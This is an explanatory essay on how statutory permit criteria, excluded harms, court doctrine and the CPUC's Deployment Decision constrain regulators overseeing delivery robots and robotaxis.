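# How limits on what a regulator may consider shape the oversight of deployed AI

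## Permits, criteria and the ways a law can narrow them

Governments control many risky activities by requiring permission. A company that wants to run driverless taxis, fly delivery drones or put up a cell tower generally needs approval from a public body, which may decide only on certain grounds. Legislators usually set these grounds by statute, often before anyone has seen the technology in daily use. A permitting criterion is a finding or factor that the body must or may weigh when it grants, conditions, suspends or refuses a permit. An excluded harm is a harm that the body may not weigh, or says it may not.

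Harms that a regulator may not consider matter more as artificial intelligence (AI) moves into machines that operate among the public. A drone that has flown for years without hitting anything can still film a family in its garden, and a robotaxi with a good crash record can still stop in traffic and hold up everyone behind it. Whether the permitting body can respond depends on the wording of its statute, how its lawyers read it, and sometimes a rule that the body itself wrote years earlier.

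### What a permit is, and what its criteria do

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of "permission to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". The grant is authorised by statute, and courts can review it. The paper places permits between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. Permits range from general to specific. A general permit makes a whole class of activity lawful until the agency withdraws approval, while a specific permit makes the activity lawful only after the agency has reviewed and approved the particular applicant. Specific permits cost more to run, but the agency learns who is doing what and can fit the terms to the case.

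A permit attaches to a named operator and a continuing activity, so the body that issued it can later change the terms. A product standard, by contrast, applies to everyone who makes a product, and in the United States a carmaker whose brakes meet the standard may sell the car without prior approval. A recall reaches products already on the market and requires the maker to repair a defect, but it gives the regulator no say over how many cars operate, where, or at what hours. A lawsuit usually follows an injury, and the court decides only between the parties before it.

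Criteria govern a different decision at each stage of a permit. Pennsylvania's law on sidewalk delivery robots, in Justia's *2025 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, lets the state transportation department issue, renew, condition, suspend, revoke or deny an authorization. When the department grants an authorization, the criteria determine who may start operating. If it adds a condition, such as a speed cap, the condition must serve one of the criteria. If the operator later asks for a change, such as a larger area or longer hours, the department can reconsider earlier questions, but only those the criteria cover. For a suspension, the criteria determine how serious a problem must be before the department may act.

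The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a company that wants to carry passengers or goods without a human driver to state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a stable stop if the driving system fails, and that they carry a recording device, comply with federal safety standards, and are registered and insured. The company must also certify that the state's Department of Public Safety has a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Once the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles verifies that the application is in order, it "shall approve" it, and the authorization does not expire.

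Suspending an authorization because a vehicle is dangerous is much harder. The department must find that the vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public, which the statute limits to operation that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department must then give the company notice and a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company does not fix it, the department issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten more to complete it before the suspension takes effect. The company can then demand a hearing, and if the state hearings office does not hold one within 60 days of the final determination, the authorization is automatically reinstated. By contrast, the department may suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to supply a current document.

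The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, also entitles a licence holder to notice and a chance to comply before a federal agency suspends the licence, except where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The Texas procedure for dangerous vehicles has no such exception, so it gives the regulator less freedom to act in an emergency.

### Four kinds of limit

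Under a closed list, the body must issue the permit once the applicant satisfies the findings set out in the statute. The Texas authorization is one example. The Supreme Court considered another in *National Ass'n of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007), as summarized by ELR. The Environmental Protection Agency had transferred water-pollution permitting to Arizona without first reviewing the effect on the state's 60 threatened and endangered species. The Court held that "shall approve" was mandatory and that the statute's nine criteria were exclusive, so the agency had no discretion to refuse. The duty to protect species applied only to discretionary acts, so it did not apply to the transfer. A closed list can therefore prevent duties in other statutes from applying.

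How far such a list limits the regulator depends largely on how broad its items are. California's vehicle code, as LegiScan reproduces it, also has a "shall approve" clause for driverless cars, but the state's motor vehicle department must first be satisfied that the vehicles are "safe to operate on public roads". Making that finding takes far more judgment than checking a Texas insurance statement.

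A forbidden factor is a consideration that a statute expressly bars a body from using as a reason for its decision. In a well-known example, Congress barred cities from refusing a cell tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions comply with federal limits. A city keeps its discretion over other matters and may hear residents' concerns about radiation, but it needs another reason to refuse the tower.

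Split authority means that two or more bodies each judge only part of the risk of the same system. In Texas, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the motor vehicle department controls authorizations, while the Department of Public Safety and local police enforce traffic law. An officer can cite a company for a blocked lane but cannot restrict its fleet. The motor vehicle department can restrict the fleet, but it says it is unlikely to act on anything short of the serious-injury standard.

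The last kind of limit is silence, where a statute does not mention a harm and the agency concludes that it has no power over it. The Federal Aviation Administration has treated privacy this way in its rules for small drones. The idea has a sound enough legal basis, since the Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to issue rules, orders and sanctions only within the jurisdiction that a legislature has delegated to it. But many statutes delegate in broad words such as "safety" or "the public interest", whose scope is open to interpretation. This makes silence the most disputable of the four limits, and the tests that courts apply to improper factors do not always settle the dispute.

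### Where a limit comes from, and who can lift it

These limits can come from the statute, the agency's reading of the statute, or a rule the agency made earlier, and the source determines who can remove them. To an outsider, any of these limits may look like a simple lack of legal power.

If the limit is in the statute, the legislature has to amend it, unless a court finds it unconstitutional. Amending a statute can take a while even when everyone agrees. The Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so a gap discovered in the summer of 2026 has to wait until at least January 2027, unless the governor calls a special session.

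An agency's reading of a statute is easier to change than the statute itself, because the agency can adopt a different reading and explain why, or a court can reject the old one. But it can be hard to recognize as a reading, because it often appears in a letter, a web page or a paragraph of a decision, and officials tend to present it as what the law requires. A limit can also depend on both the statute's wording and the agency's reading of it. Texas legislators, for example, chose the words "likely to result in" serious bodily injury, but the department has to decide whether a driverless car stalled across the entrance to a fire station fits those words.

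An agency's own rule binds it until it changes the rule, normally by publishing a proposal, taking comments and adopting a final text. TxDMV's timetable shows roughly how long rulemaking takes when an agency is simply carrying out the legislature's instructions. S.B. 2807 took effect on September 1, 2025, the last of the implementing rules took effect on February 27, 2026, and the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, about nine months after the law took effect.

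### Preemption, savings clauses and the courts

A lower government's law may also be preempted, meaning displaced by a higher government's law. Preemption is express when the higher law's text provides for it. It is implied when the text does not, but a court concludes that the higher government has taken over the whole field, that nobody could obey both laws, or that the lower law would obstruct the purpose of the higher one. A savings clause preserves specified state or local laws, or lawsuits, despite preemption.

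Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots, published in Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, limits local regulation. A municipality may ban the robots from a road or pedestrian area if it determines, after consulting the operator, that they would be a hazard. Otherwise it "may not regulate" their operation there. It can still enforce "any law, rule or regulation" as it relates to the robots, which presumably means that police can apply existing rules to them. Iowa and West Virginia also limit local regulation. The Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* allows bans only where robots would be a safety hazard and rules out extra local licences, fees and limits on hours that are inconsistent with state law. The West Virginia Legislature bars local limits on hours or zones.

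Judicial review is a court's check on whether an agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons. A judge who finds a fault usually sends the decision back to the agency rather than issuing or cancelling the permit directly. To bring a challenge, a person needs standing, which in federal court means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that the court can remedy. Standing tends to favour permit holders, because a company that loses its authorization has an obvious injury. S.B. 2807 also sets out how such a company can get a hearing and then go to court, but those provisions create no appeal for a resident who thinks the department wrongly failed to act.

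### Why deployed AI fits fixed criteria badly

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation of machines such as self-driving vehicles tends to concentrate on testing and certification before use. That works best if the machine keeps behaving as it did in the test, but a software update can change its behaviour overnight. Texas gives companies 30 days to report material changes to the information they filed, but that information consists of contact details, vehicle descriptions and general statements of capability. An update could make every car more hesitant at junctions while all the filed information remained accurate.

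Updates also go to many machines at once. If a shared driving program misjudges a type of junction, every car that meets such a junction may end up in the wrong place, whereas a human driver's misjudgement misplaces only one. Reed and colleagues describe a related risk in finance, where software agents from different firms, trained on overlapping data, may converge on the same strategy without collusion. Criteria applied to one vehicle at a time can miss shared faults, which may be trivial in each vehicle but serious across a thousand. Biber and Ruhl point out that the federal wetlands programme already limits general permits to activities whose harm is low both individually and cumulatively.

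Reed and colleagues use "recipient" for a person who experiences an AI system's action but had no part in producing it. The drafters of vehicle law have long considered occupants and crash victims, but they have had less occasion to consider people whom a machine films, delays or obstructs.

### A delivery robot under each limit

Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots on a city's sidewalks and keeps the footage their cameras record of passers-by. After an overnight update, the robots begin waiting for orders at the foot of curb ramps, where wheelchair users cannot get past them. Nobody has been injured, but residents ask the state transportation department to suspend the company's permit.

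Under a closed list of criteria, the department had to issue the permit once the company showed that its robots had brakes and insurance and weighed less than the maximum. The department can suspend the permit only if one of those facts changes, so the official handling the complaint may fully believe it and still have no ground to act.

A law could instead give the department wide discretion but forbid it to base any decision on a robot's collection of images. The department could then order the robots off the ramps, but it could not cite their cameras as a reason. An order that mentioned both problems would be open to a court challenge from the company.

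When authority is split, the department judges mechanical safety, the city polices obstruction, and the attorney general enforces privacy law. The robots are mechanically sound, so the department has no grounds to act. The city can ticket each robot that blocks a ramp, but the update that sent the robots there stays in place. The attorney general can act only on the footage.

Finally, suppose the statute requires the department to ensure "safe operation" without defining the term. The department has always taken that to mean no collisions, so it closes the file. A new director could decide, without new legislation, that a robot that forces a wheelchair user into the roadway is unsafe. If the department had written the narrow meaning into a formal rule, the director would have to amend the rule first. A court could also correct the reading if someone with standing sued. The wheelchair user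 probably has standing, but someone whom a robot filmed once on the way to work would have a harder time establishing it.

Pennsylvania is close to this last version. The department there has "sole regulatory authority", outside the municipal exceptions, to ensure safe operation. Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes* (2026) lists its criteria for an authorization: a complete application, the ability to comply with the robot law, and no knowing falsehoods or deliberate omissions. The criteria don't include privacy or wheelchair access. However, the department "may" issue an authorization, whereas its Texas counterpart "shall", and the Pennsylvania department may be able to consider obstruction. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, the robots count as pedestrians but must yield to all other pedestrians in a pedestrian area, so an operator whose robots keep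 blocking ramps arguably lacks the ability to comply. The department has no similar basis for considering the cameras. It also might not learn of either problem from the company, because it can demand accident reports only for bodily injury, death and property damage.

When delivery robots reached Philadelphia in March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the city could restrict them at hazardous spots but could not set up its own licensing system. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, describes how Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old resident, made a habit of standing in front of the robots for a few minutes, until she was arrested on October 14. A landowner can act more easily because it doesn't have to make a statutory finding first. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot tests after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted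 that a robot had partly blocked a curb ramp, according to a report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021).

Chicago decides for itself whether to allow delivery robots. When the City of Chicago (2022) proposed a two-year pilot permit, its transportation commissioner wanted to learn whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", a far broader question than whether they hurt anyone. These broad criteria have not led the city to act quickly. Robotics & Automation News' *Chicago residents push to pause delivery robot pilot* reports that more than 800 people signed a petition for a pause over safety, accessibility and privacy, and ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several robots blocking a sidewalk that September. After robots ran into bus shelters, Government Technology reported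 that the pilot will lapse in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, so supporters need a vote to continue it, while opponents do not need one to end it.

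## What courts let an agency weigh

A state official who decides that a delivery robot blocking a curb ramp is unsafe, or that the ramp is outside the department's responsibility, may have to defend that decision in court. US judges apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which they set aside agency decisions that are unreasoned or rest on factors the statute does not allow. The phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers only federal agencies, but many states have similar laws. The leading Supreme Court cases concern seat belts, air pollution, trucks and uranium. None involves AI, but a robotaxi company or an angry neighbour would base most of their arguments on them.

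### The seat belt case

In 1977 the federal Department of Transportation told carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The department's vehicle safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It had assumed 60 percent of new cars would get airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion. It withdrew the requirement, and insurance companies sued.

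Under the statute, NHTSA's standards had to be practicable and "meet the need for motor vehicle safety". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White held for the Court that the withdrawal was arbitrary. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, and NHTSA had not written a sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. They split five to four over the belts, because Justice Rehnquist and three others thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about whether people would use them.

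Under White's opinion, a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors "which Congress has not intended it to consider" or "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". A rule is also normally arbitrary if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be attributed to expertise.

The same harm can lead an agency either to rely on an improper factor or to ignore an important one, so officials can't protect themselves by always choosing the narrower reading of a statute. For example, a robot might force a wheelchair user into the roadway. If "safe operation" in the permit statute covers that danger, a department that closes the file has ignored an important aspect of the problem. If the phrase covers only the robot's brakes and steering, a department that suspends the permit over the incident has relied on an improper factor.

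The Court also refused to consider reasons that NHTSA had not given at the time. The carmakers' lawyers argued that airbags would be hard to fit in small cars and might provoke public hostility. Those might have been good reasons, but a court may not uphold an agency's decision on grounds the agency did not rely on.

Scholars differ over how strict this review should be. Pierce (2026) describes *State Farm* as a demanding version of the duty to give reasons, while Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should be highly deferential once they have settled what the statute means. The opinion supports both views, since White called the scope of review narrow and then sent the decision back. The insurers won, but according to the Justice Department, the replacement standard only began phasing in passive restraints on September 1, 1986, nearly five years after NHTSA had withdrawn the old one, and the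 phase-in took four years.

### When cost is off limits and when it is compulsory

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 it tightened the limits for ozone and particulate matter. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states argued that it should have considered what compliance would cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA could not consider cost when setting these limits.

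The challengers made a respectable argument that an expensive rule can also harm health, by closing factories and impoverishing the people who worked there. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, called this "unquestionably true". But Congress had known it too, and had expressly told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act. Scalia reasoned that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", so he refused to find the same permission in vague words like "requisite".

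The provision does not expressly forbid the EPA to consider cost. The Court inferred the ban from the wording and from the rest of the Act, so a factor can be off limits even if the statute does not expressly prohibit it. People who draft AI laws could therefore exclude a factor by accident. Suppose a legislature adds a strong privacy clause to one chapter of a robot law but does not change the chapter on permits. A company's lawyers could then argue that the legislature knew how to mention privacy and chose to leave it out of the permit criteria.

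The exclusion of cost in *Whitman* did limited damage because states may still weigh it when they decide which polluters must cut emissions and by how much. Excluding a harm is more serious when no other body can consider it.

Fourteen years later, in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court found the opposite mistake under the same Act. Congress had told the EPA to regulate mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants if, after a study, it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider later when setting emission limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could quantify only $4 million to $6 million in annual benefits from cutting the hazardous pollutants themselves, although cuts in other pollution brought the total benefits to tens of billions.

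The Court held, by five votes to four, that the EPA had acted unreasonably. Scalia, again writing for the majority, thought that "appropriate" naturally includes all the relevant factors, and that cost was plainly one of them. He distinguished *Whitman* as a case about narrower words. Justice Kagan, writing for the dissenters, agreed that the EPA had to consider cost at some point but thought it could do so when it set the limits. About ten months later, the agency issued a new finding that considered cost.

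The majority used "cost" to mean any disadvantage of regulating, including harm to health. It thought it absurd that, on the EPA's reading, regulation would be "appropriate" even if the equipment that removed the pollutants injured people more than the pollutants did. A permit statute that used the word "appropriate" would probably let an official consider blocked traffic or intrusive cameras without mentioning either. "Safe" is closer to the language in *Whitman* because it names a particular goal, and a court will want to know how the harm affects safety.

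*Whitman*'s rule survived a direct challenge in June 2026, in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The Biden administration had lowered the limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups and Republican-led states challenged the new limit, and after the change of president the EPA opposed it too. ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) reports that the EPA asked the court to cancel the limit, partly on the ground that the agency had failed to consider costs. The court refused. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* treats the ruling as an example of judges refusing to let the government change a regulation without following the proper procedure. The Kentucky Attorney General has since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the EPA may consider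 cost and feasibility when it revises a limit ahead of schedule.

### Reasons for doing nothing

Most complaints about excluded harms concern an agency that will not act. In 1999 a group of private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the EPA Administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA refused in 2003 because it thought it lacked the power. It added that it would not regulate even if it could, because other federal programmes were already addressing climate change and regulating cars might weaken the president's position in negotiations with other countries.

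In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five justices rejected both positions. They held that greenhouse gases fell within the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, and that the agency had to exercise judgment only about whether the gases endangered people. Justice Stevens wrote that the word "judgment" was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The EPA could decline to regulate if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reason grounded in the statute, rather than in diplomacy, for being unable or unwilling to decide.

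The EPA had also argued that cutting carbon dioxide from cars meant improving their fuel economy, which Congress had assigned to the Department of Transportation. The Court answered that the two agencies' duties might overlap, but that this did not release the EPA from its own. The same reasoning would help challenge an agency that declines to act on robotaxi problems because another agency is responsible for them, provided that its own statute also covers those problems.

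Scalia (2007) objected in dissent that the majority was "narrowing the universe of potential reasonable bases to a single one", namely that the science was too uncertain. He thought an agency could sensibly put off a judgment for other reasons, and that the statute didn't rule them out. His objection has some force, because the Act specified what the EPA had to consider when it made a judgment but was much less clear about when it had to make one.

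The decision also helps residents less than it might seem to, because it concerned a petition for a new rule, and courts are far more reluctant to review a refusal to enforce an existing one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. Asking an agency to suspend one company's permit looks a lot like asking for enforcement. Under federal law, at least, an opponent would do better to petition for a general rule about blocked ramps than to demand action against a particular fleet.

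Even the successful petition took more than ten years to produce a binding standard. The EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it issued its first standards for cars in 2010. It repealed the finding in February 2026, as Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* recounts, and returned to the view that the Act does not let it regulate cars for their effect on the global climate.

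### Effects an agency cannot prevent

A narrow permitting statute can also limit what an agency has to find out. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of their major actions, but it does not require a particular decision. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court considered whether a truck safety agency had to study pollution from Mexican trucks. The president intended to let the trucks operate throughout the United States once the agency had written rules for registering and inspecting them. The agency studied the effects of its inspections but not the exhaust from the additional trucks.

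The Court unanimously held that this was enough. By statute, the agency "shall register" any carrier that is willing and able to comply with the safety and insurance rules. It could not turn away a safe, insured truck because of its exhaust, so the agency was not legally a cause of the pollution. A study would also have been of little use, since the agency could not have acted on the results.

Texas's closed list for driverless vehicles has the same structure. A federal agency with such a list would not have to study how its permits affected traffic, because it could not refuse a permit over those effects. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it tends to preserve the limit, because an agency that need not study the excluded harm may have little evidence to offer when legislators ask whether the list is too short.

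*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) limited the effects an agency must study before approving a project. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board's environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court wanted a fuller account of the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the Board did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and noted that the Board did not regulate drilling or refining. He also told courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope of a study.

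Justice Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, would have relied on *Public Citizen* alone. In her view, the Board could not have rejected the railway because of what customers might do with the oil, so it did not have to study those consequences. The majority's approach gives agencies more discretion, because they can be excused from studying a remote effect without a finding that they lacked the power to act on it.

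Neither case forbids an agency to gather information. An agency that cannot refuse a permit over traffic delays might still be allowed to collect data on them. Officials sometimes treat "we need not study this" as if it meant "we may not consider this", but only the permitting statute can support the second claim.

### Giving a permitted reason for a forbidden worry

An official who cannot act on one harm will naturally look for another reason to reach the same result. The leading cases on whether this works come from nuclear power, where federal law reserves radiation safety almost entirely to the federal government. A savings clause in the Atomic Energy Act leaves states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The same state law may therefore be valid or invalid depending on why the state passed it. (Purpose matters less for vehicle standards, where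 federal law displaces certain state rules whatever the motive.)

In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court agreed with them that a state could not impose a moratorium out of concern about safety. But California said its concern was money, because plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, and customers would pay for the lost power.

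The Court accepted that explanation and upheld the law. It declined to search for the state's true motive, partly because individual legislators vote for different reasons. A search would also have had little point, since a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse them on economic grounds. Safety probably influenced some votes, but the law stood because the economic problem was real and fell within the state's traditional powers.

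*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) tested how far this tolerance went. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a very large deposit argued that the state's real concern was radiation from the later stages, processing the ore and storing the waste. Federal regulators control those stages but not mining on private land. The Court upheld the ban six to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, warned against judging state laws by legislators' hidden motives. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed that the ban was valid but thought his discussion of motive unnecessary, so no majority adopted a general rule against looking at motive. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a state should not be able to use its power over mining to control radiation hazards that Congress had assigned to federal regulators.

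Courts give agencies less benefit of the doubt than they give legislatures, because agencies have to give reasons and keep a record. The challengers in *Whitman* suspected the EPA of considering cost while denying it. The Supreme Court replied in a footnote that proof of this would be grounds for throwing out the air standards, because the Administrator would not have followed the law.

An agency's real reasons are hard to prove. Courts normally will not question officials about their private thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, but they can compare the official reason with the documents. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The record showed that he had decided to add the question much earlier and then looked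 for a department to request it. Five justices concluded that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to the agency. They also accepted that officials may have political or unstated motives alongside a genuine reason.

A similar accusation failed in the 2026 air pollution case. King (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* that the challengers called the standard tainted because the EPA had considered the pollution burden on rural and minority communities. According to *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock*, everyone agreed that environmental justice and climate change were irrelevant under the statute. They disputed whether the agency had based the limit on them, and the court rejected the claim that it had.

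A regulator's order is easiest to defend when a permitted reason would justify it on its own. A department that may consider safety but not privacy can order robots off curb ramps if it has evidence that the robots force people into traffic, even if its officials also dislike the robots' cameras. An order to delete footage after 24 hours would be harder to defend as a safety measure, because deleting footage doesn't prevent collisions. Cell tower disputes often mix permitted and excluded reasons too, with complaints about the view alongside fears about radiation.

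One event can cause both a safety harm and another kind of harm. A stalled robotaxi that makes commuters late may also keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. A regulator that may consider only safety can act because of the ambulance delay, and the commuters will benefit too. But it should collect evidence about emergency response rather than just relabel data on traffic delays as safety data.

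### Old words and new harms

In 2015 the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan to cut carbon dioxide from existing power plants, under a provision that let it set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". Earlier rules had mostly relied on equipment or practices that made an individual plant cleaner. The Clean Power Plan also assumed that electricity production would shift from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices held that the provision did not let the EPA base limits on that shift.

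Chief Justice Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims power of great economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. He stressed that the provision was a "gap-filler" that the EPA had used only a handful of times since 1970, for pollutants such as acid mist and landfill gases. Congress had also considered and rejected similar programmes. The dictionary definition of "system" could support the EPA's reading, but he did not think the word clearly authorized the agency to decide how the whole country should generate its electricity.

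*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to small questions as well as large ones. Herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but mentioned payment only for some other fleets. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one adopted early and held consistently.

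Critics argue that these cases make it harder to apply old laws to new problems. Legislators cannot foresee every technology, and Justice Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress delegates broadly so that agencies can respond to new and big problems. Under *Loper Bright*, courts can still give weight to an agency's consistent reading of a statute, which also counts against an agency that has treated "safety" as crash prevention for decades and now wants it to cover something else. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could license the release of advanced AI models, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. They add that even with new legislation, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

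*Loper Bright* changed who interprets the statute, but a court may well conclude that the statute gives the agency a choice. The Court recognized in that opinion that Congress sometimes gives agencies flexibility through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and it cited *Michigan v. EPA* as an example. In such cases, the court decides how far the discretion extends, then checks whether the agency used it reasonably. Bolinder warns judges to keep those two steps separate, since confusing them would in effect restore *Chevron*. Broad delegations are also constitutional. In *Whitman*, the Court listed several it had upheld, including powers to regulate the airwaves and approve railway mergers in the "public interest".

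Later decisions suggest that old statutes can still cover new things. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a gun law from 1968 could cover some kits from which buyers assemble untraceable weapons at home. In January of that year, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the federal "net neutrality" rules because it read the definitions in communications law as putting broadband in a lightly regulated category, but in August it upheld rules that require telephone companies to report leaks of customers' personal data. It based the August ruling partly on the same body of law's ban on "unjust or unreasonable" practices, which dates from 1934. The drafters of that ban cannot have been thinking of hacked databases, but they described the prohibited conduct in general terms.

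So the outcome depends a good deal on how far the agency extends its authority. A regulator that already issues permits for delivery robots has a strong case if it decides that forcing a wheelchair user into traffic is unsafe, because it is using "unsafe" in its ordinary sense and affecting one modest industry. It would have a weaker case for treating footage of passers-by as a safety problem, unless there is evidence that someone used the footage to stalk or rob people. If a federal agency read the word "safety" as a power to license all advanced AI, that reading would conflict directly with *West Virginia*.

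*Loper Bright* can also help people who want an agency to do more. An agency that reads its statute narrowly no longer gets deference for that reading either, so a city or an injured resident can ask a judge to reject it. They still need standing, and the agency's decision must be one that courts are willing to review. If they succeed, the agency can no longer say that the law prevents it from acting, although it may keep some discretion over what to do.

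The risk is that they lose and the court adopts the narrow reading as the best one, which would now bind the next director as well. Under *Chevron*, an agency with an ambiguous statute could often change its reading after an election, even if a court had upheld the old one. The Federal Communications Commission changed its classification of broadband this way several times. Now, after such a ruling, the agency's interpretation becomes in practice a limit that only the legislature or a higher court can remove.

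State courts will settle such questions for most robotaxis and delivery robots, and they need not follow *West Virginia* or *Loper Bright*. Some states are moving in the same direction anyway. Under a 2025 Texas law, courts need not defer to a state agency's reading of a statute. That same year, the California Supreme Court abandoned an especially deferential test for decisions of the state's utilities commission. Judges in both states now have more freedom to reject an agency's reading of a word like "safety" as too broad or too narrow.

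## Robotaxi permits at the California Public Utilities Commission

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose rooftop solar decision led to that 2025 ruling, sets electricity rates and also licenses companies that carry passengers for hire, including driverless services. A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put the cars on the road and another from the CPUC to carry paying passengers.

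Since 2023, officials in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego have asked the Commission to consider what happens when robotaxis stop in front of a fire engine, a bus or a tram. The Commission agrees that such stops are hazardous, but it has approved all four applications for driverless paid service that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed between 2022 and 2026. Its permit criteria concern passengers, and it leaves oversight of how the cars drive to the DMV.

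### The 2020 Deployment Decision

The Commission adopted those criteria in November 2020, in an order known as the Deployment Decision, and modified them in May 2021. Under a 2018 pilot programme, companies could carry passengers in self-driving cars but could not charge them. The Deployment Decision allowed fares and set four goals for the programme: to "protect passenger safety", widen access to the technology, improve transport for disadvantaged communities and reduce emissions.

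An applicant must already hold a DMV permit and submit a map of its operational design domain, meaning the roads, hours, speeds and weather in which the DMV has approved its cars to drive. At least one representative car must have run on California roads for 30 days since the DMV issued the permit. The company must also explain how it will tell passengers that the car has no driver and how it will get their consent.

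The Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company explains how it limits risk to riders, is the main document the Commission judges for itself. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the plan must cover how riders find, enter and leave the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, how the company handles complaints, and how all this works for people with disabilities. If strangers will share rides, the plan must also address assault and harassment. Commission staff check that the plan is complete and that its methods of protecting passengers are reasonable.

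One item on the list covers events outside the car. The company must explain how it will respond to "unsafe scenarios outside and within the vehicle, such as hostile individuals". The example suggests that the drafters were thinking of threats to the rider rather than dangers the car might pose to other people.

The Deployment Decision set no performance standards for the cars. The Commission preferred to collect data and revisit the question when the industry was more mature. That was sensible in 2020, when no company was yet selling driverless rides in California and any target would have been a guess.

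The procedure mattered as much as the criteria. A company applies by "advice letter", a short written process that the Commission also uses for routine utility business. The commissioners vote on a company's first driverless application, but staff can approve later changes to the safety plan if they only have to decide "as a technical matter" whether the change fits what the Commission has already authorized. Anyone may protest, but a protest may not reopen an earlier Commission order, and it may not rest on policy objections if the company is following the Commission's rules. A city therefore cannot use a protest to argue that the criteria are too narrow.

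### A broader statute

The statute is less restrictive, and neither section 5352 nor section 5381 of the Public Utilities Code limits the Commission to considering the people inside the car. Section 5352 describes carrying passengers for pay on public roads as a business "affected with a public interest" and lists "to promote carrier and public safety" among the law's purposes. Under section 5381, the Commission may supervise every such carrier and do whatever is "necessary and convenient" for that task, as long as it complies with the rest of the chapter.

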